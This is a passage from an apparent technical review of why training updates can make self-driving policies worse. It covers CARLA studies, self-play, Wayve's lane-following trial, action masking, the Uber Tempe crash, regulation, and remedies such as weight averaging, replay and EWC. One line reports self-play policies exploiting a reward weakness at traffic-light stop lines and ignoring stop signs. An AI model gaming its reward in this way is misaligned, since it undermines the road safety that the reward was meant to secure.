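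Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on 36 longer CARLA routes with more complex traffic. They tested 82 variants of a modern driving network. Some were checkpoints saved every 10 epochs (passes through the training data) during a 40-epoch run. They impaired others on purpose by switching off 10 to 30 per cent of the network's units at random. Their main measure was CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions.

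Two error measures that had correlated at about 0.65 with success in the 2018 study correlated at only 0.22 and 0.56 with the driving score. A new measure, which gives more weight to moments when the network is uncertain, reached 0.69. Aich and colleagues also counted collisions, red-light violations and missed stop signs separately, so their data could show whether one type of failure became more common while another became rarer. But they pooled all 82 variants to calculate the correlations, so the correlations don't show the order in which the checkpoints arose.

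### The same training, different drivers

If small changes in the weights have large effects on driving, two training runs that differ only by chance should produce systems that drive noticeably differently. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained the same network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. They report that the success rate in dense traffic could change by up to 42 per cent. Starting from weights already trained on ordinary photographs reduced this only slightly, to 38 per cent, but reduced the figure for an empty town to 4 per cent. They call these figures a variance in the paper's table and a change in success rate in its text, so the figures give only a rough idea of the spread.

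The runs differed in how they failed as well as in how often. One network collided with other vehicles much more frequently and seemed to have learned to brake in fewer kinds of situation. Another, trained with the same procedure, had fewer such collisions but tended to stop for no reason and run out of time. A company that retrained its network from scratch could likewise swap one kind of failure for another without deliberately changing anything.

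Some of this spread may come from the choice of checkpoint. Codevilla and colleagues measured the error on held-back recordings every 20,000 steps, stopped a run once that error had risen three times, and tested the checkpoint from that point. Their earlier study had found that this kind of error only weakly predicts how well a system drives. If driving performance swings during a run, two runs could differ only because one stopped at a better moment. They tested one checkpoint per run, so this effect can't be separated from lasting differences between runs.

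The 2019 study also found that more data could make the driving worse. Of networks trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, those with 10 hours did best in most conditions. One cause was that a stopped car in the recordings was nearly always still stopped a moment later. The networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, and with more data a larger share of trips failed because the car stopped and never started again. All the recordings came from one small simulated town, so the extra hours added little variety. A large fleet collects far more varied data, but most of its driving is also routine.

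### Falls followed by a recovery

In one study, the measured safety of a car first declined and then improved. Hoshino, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning*, used reinforcement learning in the CARLA simulator to teach a car to take a racetrack corner while sliding sideways. The car entered the corner at 108 kilometres per hour. The reward was 1 if it stayed within 8 metres of the centre line until the end of the test period and 0 if it did not, so the average reward estimated the probability of staying safe. The researchers kept the throttle at or above 60 per cent so that the car could not stay safe by standing still.

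Hoshino and colleagues ran the training eight times at each of four learning rates. The average reward fell gradually, then began to rise. The rise began sooner at higher learning rates, but lowering the rate from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁵ gave a better final result. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, the reward dropped to zero in six of the eight runs. A few runs also collapsed at the best setting, and the published curve omits them, so training looks more reliable than it was. For their final demonstration, they chose a checkpoint from episode 90,000 because it drove best in closed-loop tests.

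This decline is evidence of getting worse first, but the network was learning the manoeuvre from scratch, so it doesn't show a competent driver losing its skill. The rewards also came from training episodes, in which methods of this kind normally try some actions at random, so part of the decline could come from those random actions rather than the policy's preferred ones. In an easier task, keeping to a lane at 5 to 15 metres per second, Hoshino and colleagues describe large variation early in training rather than a decline. Ten runs then settled at similar values after about 20,000 episodes.

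In *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), a network that had already learned a good deal got worse during further training. Soon after epoch 10, its error on held-back recordings jumped to 37 times the previous level. Its score for recognising turns, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.78 to zero, meaning it no longer identified any turns correctly. The error returned to its old level around epoch 20 and the turn score around epoch 22. By epochs 50 to 53, the error was roughly half its epoch 10 level and the turn score had reached 0.82.

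This run got worse and then better than before, although it was measured on recordings rather than by driving. Unlike with the walking robots, the loss rose too, so an engineer watching it would have noticed. The study also reported turns separately, which matters because they made up only 5 to 6 per cent of the data. By the end of training, the error on left turns was still about 2.6 times the error on straight driving.

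Performance can also drop at the start of fine-tuning, when reinforcement learning begins to update a policy pretrained on recordings. Many methods use a second network to estimate how much reward each action will bring. Some keep these estimates low during pretraining to avoid overrating actions that are rare in the recordings.

Suppose waiting for a gap at a junction actually earns 8 points and nosing into the traffic earns 5, but the pretrained estimates are 3 and 2. The policy waits, which is the better choice. If the car happens to try nosing in first, the estimate for that action rises towards 5 while the estimate for waiting stays at 3. Training then favours nosing in until the car learns what waiting earns. If the pretrained estimate for waiting had been close to 8, trying nosing in first would not have changed the policy's choice.

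*CLEAR* (2026) reports how much fine-tuning had improved driving by the end of training. On a CARLA benchmark with long, complex routes, earlier methods failed every route even after large-scale imitation learning. Fine-tuning by reinforcement learning in simulation then improved the networks on every measure. On Bench2Drive, another CARLA benchmark, the fine-tuned system had the highest driving score and success rate of the systems compared. The paper's tables compare networks only before and after fine-tuning, so they cannot show whether performance dropped temporarily in between.

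### Steady gains from self-play

Some of the best evidence for steady improvement comes from self-play, in which the policy being trained drives every car in the simulated scene. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves, so the situations get harder without anyone designing them. The paper names GigaFlow, a self-play system from 2025, as the most comprehensive demonstration of self-play in driving. GigaFlow's policies trained only on synthetic maps, with cars that all handled alike, but they still coped well with different conditions.

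Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, extended the approach to networks that drive from camera images. They first trained a small teacher by reinforcement learning, giving it the exact positions of roads and cars. A larger student then drove every car in the scene using only simple rendered images, and at each moment the teacher supplied the path it would have taken from there. Finally, they adapted the student's image processing to real camera data. They report that driving performance improved in proportion to the amount of self-play training.

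Progress should be steadier here than in imitation from recordings, because if the student drifts towards the kerb, its next lesson starts from there and shows it how to get back. Recordings of good drivers rarely show this. Block and colleagues' informal trial with recoveries is consistent with this expectation.

*Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) also reports encouraging results. The researchers trained policies from scratch on thousands of scenarios taken from real traffic. Within a day of training on a single graphics processor, the policies nearly solved the whole training set. They were only partly robust in unfamiliar kinds of scene, but a few minutes of further training brought them close to perfect there. This is strong evidence against any general rule that more training makes driving worse. It is weaker evidence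 against brief drops in performance, because a policy could get worse for an hour and still finish the day with an excellent result.

A rising average can also hide a decline in the hardest cases. Rowe and colleagues tested their networks in HUGSIM, a photorealistic simulator with four levels of difficulty. With one planner design, the version trained on human driving averaged 35.7 and the self-play version averaged 38.5. Self-play raised the score on medium scenes from 34.6 to 51.9 but lowered it by a third on the most extreme scenes, from 32.5 to 21.6. With a simpler planner, the extreme score hardly differed, at 24.6 against 25.8. These figures compare two training methods rather than two checkpoints of one run, but a company that switched the first planner from the human-driving version to the self-play version would have raised its average score while performing worse in extreme scenes.

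In self-play, a policy trains among copies of itself, so the traffic changes as the policy does. The policy can get better at driving among its copies without getting better at driving among people. *SPACeR* (2025) names divergence from human behaviour as one of the main obstacles to using self-play on real roads, since a policy that maximises its reward may act unpredictably and fail to coordinate with human drivers.

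Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* by changing how the other cars drove. They scored a scene zero if the car caused a collision, left the road or failed to reach its goal. On 1,000 highly interactive scenes, a self-play policy scored 59.5 out of 100 when the other cars also used a self-play policy of this kind, 46.7 when they followed simple rules and 38.8 when they replayed recorded human driving. The researchers conclude that policies trained purely by self-play overfit to their training opponents.

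The scores are weaker evidence for this conclusion than they seem. A simple rule-based planner, which had no training opponents to overfit to, also saw its score fall, from 20.5 in self-play traffic to 12.1 in recorded traffic. Recorded cars don't react, which makes driving among them harder for any planner that expects them to. The self-play policy also scored far higher than the rule-based planner in all three kinds of traffic.

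Some failures appear only when researchers test for them specifically. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes policies trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where the team eventually wants to use them. In specially constructed scenarios, the policies almost always turned from the correct lane, and they got through intersections without collisions. But they also ignored stop signs, exploited a weakness in the reward at traffic-light stop lines and relied too heavily on other cars to give way. More training with the same reward might not fix the stop-line problem, because the behaviour earns reward.

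### What the benchmark scores count

The common benchmarks combine very different failures into one number. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) gives the Bench2Drive formula, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.60 for hitting a vehicle. Under one of the two scoring protocols, there is also a factor of 0.70 for each instance of driving too slowly. A completed route with two slow-driving penalties therefore scores 0.49, slightly less than a completed route on which the car hit a pedestrian. A later checkpoint that drove faster and hit more pedestrians could score higher than an earlier one.

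There are also few tests for each situation. Bench2Drive has 220 routes covering 44 scenarios, an average of five each. Suppose one checkpoint never fails in a scenario and the next fails 20 per cent of the time. The later checkpoint still has about a one-in-three chance of passing all five routes, in which case the benchmark would show no difference between the two.

### Whether performance got worse first

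| Study | System | What was measured | Did it get worse first? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block and colleagues | Simulated walking robots copying an expert | Reward every 5,000 steps, and after every step in one stretch of 10,000 | Repeatedly, while the imitation error fell smoothly |
| Codevilla and colleagues, 2018 | 45 steering networks in CARLA | Trips completed, at 11 points in each run | Unknown, because the plots mix all the runs |
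| Codevilla and colleagues, 2019 | One driving network trained 12 times in CARLA | Trips completed, with one checkpoint per run | Unknown, but the runs differed widely |
| Aich and colleagues | 82 variants of a driving network in CARLA | Driving score and separate infractions, with checkpoints 10 epochs apart | Unknown, because the analysis pools the checkpoints |
| Hoshino and colleagues | Car learning to drift in CARLA | Share of training episodes in which the car stayed within bounds | Yes, from the start of training, and some runs never recovered |
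| *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* | Driving network copying an expert | Error and recognition of turns on recordings | Yes, after epoch 10, with recovery by about epoch 22 |
| *CLEAR* | Pretrained driving networks fine-tuned in simulation | Benchmark scores before and after fine-tuning | Unknown, but better by the end |
| Rowe and colleagues | Camera-based networks trained by self-play | Driving performance with increasing amounts of training | No, they report proportional gains |
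| Cornelisse and colleagues | Policies trained from scratch by self-play | Performance on training scenarios and unfamiliar scenes | Unknown, but nearly all training scenarios solved within a day |

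## Deciding whether a car may learn on the road

A bad checkpoint can hurt someone only if it controls a car near people, so engineers can limit the danger by restricting where the weights may change and where each new policy may drive. The table lists their main options, starting with the one that puts the fewest people at risk.

| Where the policy learns | Who a bad checkpoint could hurt | What the engineers gain |
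| --- | --- | --- |
| Recorded driving and simulation | Nobody directly | As many failures as training needs, but only in situations that someone recorded or modelled |
| Closed track or private road | The safety driver and anyone who strays onto the road | Real brakes, tyres, cameras and daylight |
| Public road with a safety driver | The safety driver and other road users | Traffic that reacts to the policy |
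| Customers' cars or robotaxis in service | Passengers and other road users wherever the cars drive | Far more experience, and adaptation to local conditions |

Letting a car drive on a road and letting it learn there are separate decisions. A company can test a fixed checkpoint in traffic, record what happens and train on the recordings later. Collecting the data still exposes people to some risk, as Raji and Dobbe argue, but engineers can examine the next checkpoint before it drives. If the car learns while driving, the next checkpoint controls the car before engineers have tested it.

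### Wayve's car on a private road

Wayve's first demonstration was of the second kind. In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) put a network with random weights in control of a Renault Twizy, a 500-kilogram two-seat electric car, on 250 metres of private road. The network received images from one roof camera, along with the car's speed and steering angle, and chose the steering and a target speed. Its only task was to follow the lane. If the car left the lane and could not recover, a safety driver took over and the attempt ended. An attempt also ended if the car exceeded 10 kilometres an hour.

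The reward at each moment was the forward speed, so the total for an attempt reflected the distance covered before the driver took over. One network, the actor, chose the actions, and another, the critic, estimated how much reward would follow from them. After an attempt, while the driver moved the car back to the middle of the lane, the computer on board made 250 gradient steps, each on a batch of 64 remembered moments. This took about 25 seconds. The new policy then drove the next attempt. (The researchers skipped the gradient steps after the earliest attempts, to gather varied experience first.)

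During training, the software also added random noise to the actor's choices so that the car would try new actions. Larger noise let the car explore more, but smaller noise that quickly died away was easier for the safety driver to anticipate, so Kendall and colleagues had to balance exploration against the driver's comfort.

A car that acted at random needed 34 takeovers to cover the road, or one every 7.35 metres, and a car that drove straight ahead needed 11. The network that learned directly from camera images trained for 35 attempts, which took 37 minutes and covered 298.8 metres. In its best test it needed one takeover. Another version had an extra network that compressed each image into a short list of numbers. After 11 attempts, 15 minutes and 195.5 metres of training, this version drove the whole road without a takeover.

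According to *A self-driving car has learnt to follow lanes in 20 minutes*, a news story in Bailiwick Express, the car swerved to the side at first and needed regular intervention. Dividing the training distance by the number of attempts gives an average of 8.5 metres for the first network, barely more than for random driving, and 17.8 metres for the version with compressed images. So bad policies controlled a real car for much of the training. This was tolerable because the car moved slowly on a nearly empty road, with a driver who expected to intervene every few seconds.

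Other drivers sometimes wanted to use the road, so the researchers had an "undo" command that discarded an interrupted attempt and restored the weights from before it. They had also worked out the learning rate and other settings in a simulator, where the network reliably learned to follow a lane within ten attempts.

The experiment showed that a real car can learn a simple skill quickly, but did not include junctions, pedestrians or navigation. Kendall and colleagues also saw that their reward would become less useful as the car improved, because a driver who rarely intervenes gives the network little to learn from. The company soon shifted its focus to copying human driving, and contrasted this newer work with its first demonstration in a December 2019 post (Wayve, 2019).

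### Forbidding unsafe actions during learning

Action masking lets a policy learn while a separate program blocks any action it predicts to be unsafe. The policy can choose only from the remaining actions, however bad its current weights are. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2019), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, applied this to a car waiting to turn at an intersection without signs.

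Their network could choose to wait or to set off with an acceleration of 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 metres per second squared. The checking program worked as follows:

1. It estimated the position and speed of each nearby vehicle and assumed that the speed would stay constant.
2. It drew a region of uncertainty around each vehicle, beginning at 2 metres and growing the further ahead it predicted. The rate of growth came from errors that the researchers had measured in earlier predictions.
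3. For each of the three accelerations, it predicted where the learning car would be until it had cleared the intersection.
4. It forbade any acceleration for which the car's region would overlap with another vehicle's.

If the program forbade all three accelerations, the car waited. Checking every sequence of actions each driver might take would require far too much computing. A single car with four choices at each of 25 time steps, or five seconds of driving, has about 10¹⁵ possible sequences. Isele and colleagues therefore assumed that each vehicle would carry out one manoeuvre, and they used the region of uncertainty to cover small deviations from it.

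Each network trained on 20,000 simulated turns. One version received 1 point for completing the turn and lost 0.1 for each time step in which another car had to brake. Another was rewarded for keeping its distance. It earned 0.1 × (*d* − 10) points for a successful turn, where *d* was the smallest distance to another vehicle during the turn, in metres, and lost 1, 5 or 10 points for running out of time, depending on the experiment.

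Early in training to keep its distance, the car made many turns that brought it within 10 metres of another vehicle. After about 7,000 turns, this cluster of close passes had disappeared, and more turns kept a distance of around 20 metres. The early policies were worse than the later ones, but the mask kept their mistakes from becoming crashes, and the researchers recorded no collisions during training. A drawback was that the trained network ran out of time more often. All the learning took place in simulation, and Isele and colleagues then checked the trained policy on a real car at a T-junction in Mountain View, California.

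No collisions in 20,000 turns is encouraging but far from proof that the method is safe enough for a road. At 95 per cent confidence, the result is compatible with a true rate of one collision in about 6,700 turns. At that rate, a car that made ten such turns a day would crash roughly every two years.

The mask also depends on correct predictions of what other drivers will do. Isele and colleagues give an example in which predictions of another car's position have a typical error of 5 metres, and the mask keeps three times that distance, 15 metres, clear. Of this error, 4 metres comes from the other driver's own actions and 3 metres from noise (the squares add up, since 4² + 3² = 5²). They assume that the other driver wants to avoid a crash and adds 8 metres to the gap by reacting. The noise would then have to exceed 23 metres, or 7.67 times its typical size, to use up the margin. A general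 bound on rare deviations, Chebyshev's inequality, limits the chance of this. Halved because only errors in one direction are dangerous, the bound is

1 / (2 × 7.67²) ≈ 0.0085

which is a little under 1 per cent for each nearby vehicle. But suppose the other driver speeds up to close the gap and removes 8 metres instead of adding them. Only 7 metres remain, or 2.33 times the typical noise, and the bound becomes 1 / (2 × 2.33²) ≈ 0.09. The true chance could be far below either figure. Still, the bound rises more than tenfold because of a different assumption about one driver's intentions. Isele and colleagues acknowledge that their safety guarantees are weaker than those of some other methods because they assume that traffic is not adversarial.

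Engineers would probably have to keep the mask in the finished car. Because the mask blocks forbidden actions during training, the network gets no feedback on their consequences and doesn't learn to avoid them by itself.

### Calling on an expert

Another way to restrain a learning policy is to let an expert drive when the policy is uncertain. Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues tried this in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), using intersections without traffic lights in the CARLA simulator. The policy controlled only acceleration, while a separate program steered the car along the route.

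The method uses two warning signs. Several parts of the network, trained on different samples of past experience, each predict how much reward an action will bring. If their predictions differ widely, the situation is probably unfamiliar. The network also predicts a range of outcomes, and a wide spread among the bad ones suggests that the chosen action is risky. When either measure is high compared with its recent values, the expert takes over for a fixed number of steps. The policy then has to drive without advice during a cooldown period. It learns from both its own actions and the expert's, which go into the same store of experience.

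The best setting used five steps of advice, five steps of cooldown and an expert available for half the training. In heavy traffic, at 75 per cent of the simulator's capacity, success at unfamiliar intersections rose from 67.0 per cent without advice to 73.5 per cent. At full capacity, it rose from 55.3 to 60.7 per cent. The researchers trained each version only three times, and results varied by several percentage points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. With the expert available for three quarters of the training, success fell to 64.2 per cent in heavy traffic and 47.1 per cent at full capacity, lower than with no expert.

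These scores come from trained policies driving alone, so they show that advice can produce a better driver but not how many crashes it prevents during learning. The method would also need major changes before a real car could use it to learn on the road. The expert was CARLA's traffic program, which has access to the exact state of every vehicle. The cooldown blocks advice even if the car is about to crash, and a policy that is wrong but has low uncertainty triggers no advice. A simpler use of the same idea may transfer better to real cars. When Abouelazm and colleagues made the finished policy brake to a stop whenever its uncertainty passed a set limit, success in the 75 per cent traffic rose to 76 per cent.

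### The safety driver at Tempe

On a public road, the last protection against a bad checkpoint is often a person, as it was in the Tempe crash. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 miles an hour at night when the woman began pushing her bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what happened from the car's data:

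- 5.6 seconds before impact, the radar detected her, and the software classified her as a vehicle.
- Over the next four seconds, the classification switched repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. With each switch the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing the road.
- 1.2 seconds before impact, it predicted that she would be in the car's path. It then held back braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do, to avoid violent reactions to false alarms.
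- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, the operator began to steer. The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

Uber had not programmed the system to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk. If the system could no longer prevent a crash, it would not brake as hard as it could to make the crash less severe.

The car was probably not learning at the time. It ran software version 2018.071.3pl, and the rest of Uber's fleet of the same Volvo model used the same system. Cars that changed their own weights would soon have differed from one another. This evidence is indirect, but the failures that the NTSB describes can also be explained without a recent training update. They came from design choices people had made, such as the rule for discarding earlier positions and the one-second delay. Uber tested in Tempe partly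 to collect data for improving the software, so any learning from the drives would have come later.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a test a few days later, a police officer driving the same car could see a stand-in pedestrian from 637 feet (194 metres) away. But on the night of the crash, the operator's phone was streaming a television show. While the car was moving, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the spot where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times.

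She was an experienced operator who had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself. The NTSB treats her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one, which allowed it to run more test cars. Over the previous year, Uber's occasional checks of in-car video had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

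Uber had also disabled a technical backup, Volvo's own emergency braking, whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman moved. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to less than 10 miles an hour in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

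Action masking might not have helped. A mask that relied on the same predictions would have let the car keep driving until the last second or two, because the software did not predict before then that the woman would be in the car's path.

The Tempe operator's task was in some ways harder than that of Wayve's safety driver, who had to intervene so often that there was little chance to lose concentration, and whose car made its mistakes at low speed. Suppose a driver needs 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber's software allowed. The car stops within about 5 metres from 10 kilometres an hour, but needs about 59 metres from 45 miles (72 kilometres) an hour. A safety driver is therefore least reliable with a checkpoint that drives well for weeks and then fails once at speed, which is also the kind that is hardest to detect in other ways.

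Uber's changes after the crash suggest what supervising a test car on a public road requires. When it resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, monitored their attention in real time and left Volvo's emergency braking on. It also limited the cars to 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every developer to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before testing on the state's roads.

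### Rules for cars in service

When a car in service has no safety driver, its manufacturer has to justify its behaviour in advance. On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Manufacturers must use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that their system poses no unreasonable safety risk. They must also manage safety through a company-wide system, run credible tests (including in validated simulators), and monitor and report on the cars in service. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations, lists it as Regulation 185, covering vehicles from passenger cars and buses to goods vehicles.

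A company can keep a car's weights fixed and still monitor it in service, recording incidents and using them to train the next release. If the car learned in service, the safety case would be much harder to sustain, because the test results supporting it come from particular weights. The manufacturer would have to show after every update that the results still applied, or prove in advance that no possible update would make the car unsafe. Neither looks practical at present for a large driving network.

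### The case for fixed weights

A similar difficulty would exist without regulation. To be 95 per cent confident that a policy crashes less than once in 10,000 drives, engineers need about 30,000 crash-free drives with that policy. A car that updated its weights after every drive would use each policy for only one drive. Engineers would need evidence from driving networks before assuming that a single update changes too little to matter, because the performance of Block and colleagues' walking robots changed greatly from one training step to the next.

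Fixed weights also make failures easier to investigate and correct. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran its September 2018 software through a simulation of the crash. It reported that the new version would have recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. Uber was testing its own software, but others can at least repeat such a test on a fixed version. If every car had learned separately, investigators would have needed the exact weights from the moment of the crash. A correction for one car might also have made another worse.

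A single car would also learn slowly from its own mistakes once it drove well. If it made one serious error every 10,000 miles and drove 12,000 miles a year, it would make about one a year. A fleet of 100,000 such cars would make about 120,000. The company could train on all of those errors and test the updated system before any car used it.

The main objection to fixed weights is that simulation and recordings leave out situations found only on roads. Wayve's experiment supports this. Compressing the camera images helped little in the simulator but made learning far more reliable on the real road, where the images were much more complex. Recordings also can't show how people would react to a new policy.

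This is a good reason for driving on real roads but a weaker one for changing the car's weights there. Uber's fleet had already driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Operators told investigators they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber trained operators for such encounters. The company had the experience it needed but had not built it into the software. Letting the car adjust its own weights would not have removed a rule that people had written.

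Fixed weights have a drawback, which is that they delay corrections. A car that misjudges a new road layout may repeat the mistake every day until the next release, and so may every other car with the same software. A car that learned on the spot might correct itself after a few takeovers, and a bad update would at first affect only that car. A company with fixed weights can reduce the harm from delay by removing the road from the cars' operating domain, the set of conditions in which they may drive themselves, until it has a tested correction.

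For cars in service today, that delay is better than letting untested policies drive. That could change if engineers found a way to test each update in the car, before it took control, as thoroughly as they test a release. It might also be reasonable to let a car adjust a few numbers, such as its estimate of how strongly the brakes respond, within limits that engineers had tested.

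## Training so that an update does less harm

A new release can drive worse than the last one in some situations, even if the weights stay fixed in the cars between releases. In a closed-loop test of 21,082 cases reported in *DriveAnchor* (2026), further training with rewards raised the number of cases a driving planner passed from 9,441 to 9,656. The planner passed 969 cases it had previously failed, but failed 754 it had previously passed, about 8 per cent of its earlier passes. Engineers can change the training to reduce these new failures, but the remedy depends on the cause. For example, a method that removes noise may do nothing about conflicting gradients.

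### Averaging, smaller steps and larger batches

Weight averaging leaves the training steps as they are and keeps a second copy of the weights. After every step, the software updates this copy:

new average = *β* × old average + (1 − *β*) × current weights

Engineers then test and release the average instead of the latest weights. They commonly set *β* between 0.99 and 0.9999. The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − *β*) steps, which is 100 for 0.99 and 10,000 for 0.9999.

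In the earlier lane-keeping example, the steering parameter *k* was 0.17, 0.04, 0.151 and 0.056 at successive checkpoints, and the car kept its lane only when *k* was above 0.05. Averaging each pair of neighbouring checkpoints gives 0.105, 0.096 and 0.104, and the car would keep its lane with any of these values. Averaging also reduces random noise. If each step scattered the weights independently around a fixed value, an average with *β* = 0.999 would shrink the typical scatter by a factor of about 45. Successive weights are not independent, so the real reduction is smaller.

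Keeping an exponential moving average of the weights needs memory for one more copy of them and very little computation. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, found that it also lessens the need to lower the learning rate during training, because averaging already reduces noise. It was also the most effective remedy for Block and colleagues' walking robots.

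But if the weights move steadily in one direction, the average trails them by about 1/(1 − *β*) steps, so a high *β* suits only long runs. Averaging also can't prevent a steady deterioration. In the two-weight example, it would mostly delay the rise in the rare-case loss.

Smaller steps and larger batches reduce the noise itself. Take a single weight with curvature a, and let σ² be the variance of the gradient from one clip to the next. With a small learning rate *η* and B clips in a batch, the weight ends up scattered around its best value with

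variance ≈ *η*σ² / (2aB)

Halving the learning rate or doubling the batch halves this variance. Either change roughly doubles the computation, because training needs twice as many steps or twice as many clips per step.

Larger batches only partly solve the problem of rare cases. Even with 2,048 clips per batch, 16 times as many as in the earlier calculation, 54 per cent of batches would contain no examples of a case that appears in 0.03 per cent of clips. Larger batches also would not have prevented the rise in the two-weight example, which had no batch noise.

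### Mixing old cases into the new data

Replay adds stored clips of older situations to each batch when engineers train an existing policy on new data, so that the gradient also reflects skills the policy already has. In an ordinary training run, engineers can also use clips of rare situations more often than those situations occur on the road.

In the two-weight example, if *s* is the share of rare clips, the average gradient at the start is (3*s* − 2, −1), and its dot product with the rare-case gradient is 3*s* − 1. The first step therefore raises the rare-case loss if *s* is below one third and lowers it if *s* is above. When half the clips are rare, the rare-case loss never rises during the run, but the common case improves more slowly. Its loss after one step is 0.320, compared with 0.128 when only 1 per cent of the clips are rare. The one-third threshold applies only to this example,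 and engineers have to find a good share for a real network by trial.

*ContinualDrive* (2026) compared replay with other methods over seven successive updates of two driving planners. Each update trained a planner on one group of scenarios, and the study then tested it on all 56. One alternative to replay trains only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen network. Another, gradient projection, removes the part of each training step that would most disturb what the network learned from earlier data. The table counts the scenarios whose pass or fail result differed from the original version's after at least one update.

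| Training method | PlanTF: broken, of 32 passed | PlanTF: fixed, of 24 failed | Diffusion Planner: broken, of 48 passed | Diffusion Planner: fixed, of 8 failed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All weights | 32 | 15 | 24 | 4 |
| Adapter only | 29 | 15 | 32 | 3 |
| Replay | 23 | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Gradient projection | 27 | 14 | 4 | 3 |

Replay broke fewer scenarios than ordinary training of all the weights and fixed about as many. Still, every updated version failed at least one scenario that the original had passed. The counts include scenarios that broke after one update and recovered after another, so they overstate the lasting damage. They also come from one main run per method, so small differences are unreliable.

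Replay requires storage, extra computation and a decision about which old clips to keep. It protects only the stored situations and others like them. As a company adds more kinds of situation, each makes up a smaller share of the batch. Larger batches can maintain the number of clips of each kind, but not their share, and they require more computation.

### Penalising distance from the old policy

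Engineers can also add a penalty to the loss for moving away from the old version. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) measures the distance in the weights themselves. Its penalty is

(λ/2) × the sum over all weights of Fᵢ × (new wᵢ − old wᵢ)²

where Fᵢ estimates how strongly the loss on the old data depends on weight *i*, and λ sets the overall strength. The new training can then freely change weights that mattered little before.

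*Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares EWC with other methods on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. NAVSIM scores a path from 0 to 100 based on progress, comfort and how close the car comes to a collision, but a path that causes a collision or leaves the road normally scores zero. The paper's network scored 87.0 after imitation learning. Refining it on hard cases with EWC raised the score to 88.6 and limited forgetting, but left more hard cases unsolved than any other method in the comparison. A strong EWC penalty makes both good and bad driving behaviour harder to unlearn.

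A small change in the weights can still have a large effect on driving, as it did on the walking robots, so many reinforcement learning methods instead measure how much the policy's action probabilities change. This approach has the best-known mathematical guarantee of improvement.

### Why the guarantee is too weak to rely on

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved that

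J(new) ≥ L(new) − 4*εγα*² / (1 − *γ*)²

J is the total reward a policy earns on average. The discount *γ* makes later rewards count for less, so a reward *t* decisions ahead is multiplied by *γ*ᵗ. L(new) is a forecast of J(new) that adds the advantage of each choice the new policy makes to the old policy's performance. A choice's advantage is how much more reward it brings than the old policy's average choice in the same situation. *ε* is the size of the largest advantage, positive or negative. The policy change *α* is the largest share of probability that the new policy moves between actions in any situation.

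The forecast contains an error because it is based on the situations the old policy encounters. A car that changes lanes earlier will find itself next to different vehicles, and the forecast doesn't account for this. The last term is a penalty equal to the largest this error can be, so if a step raises the forecast by more than the penalty, the new policy must get more reward than the old one. Schulman and colleagues showed that if every step maximises the forecast minus a penalty of this kind, performance never falls.

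With *γ* = 0.99, *ε* = 1 and *α* = 0.01, the penalty is 3.96 units of reward, which is more than the step could gain. At best, a step moves a share *α* of the probability from the worst action to the best, which gains at most 2*αε* per decision. With discounting, the decisions together count as 1/(1 − *γ*) = 100 decisions, so the forecast can rise by at most 2*αε*/(1 − *γ*) = 2 units.

| Policy change *α* | Largest possible forecast gain | Penalty | Largest gain the bound can guarantee |
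| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 0.0025 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.00 | 3.96 | None |

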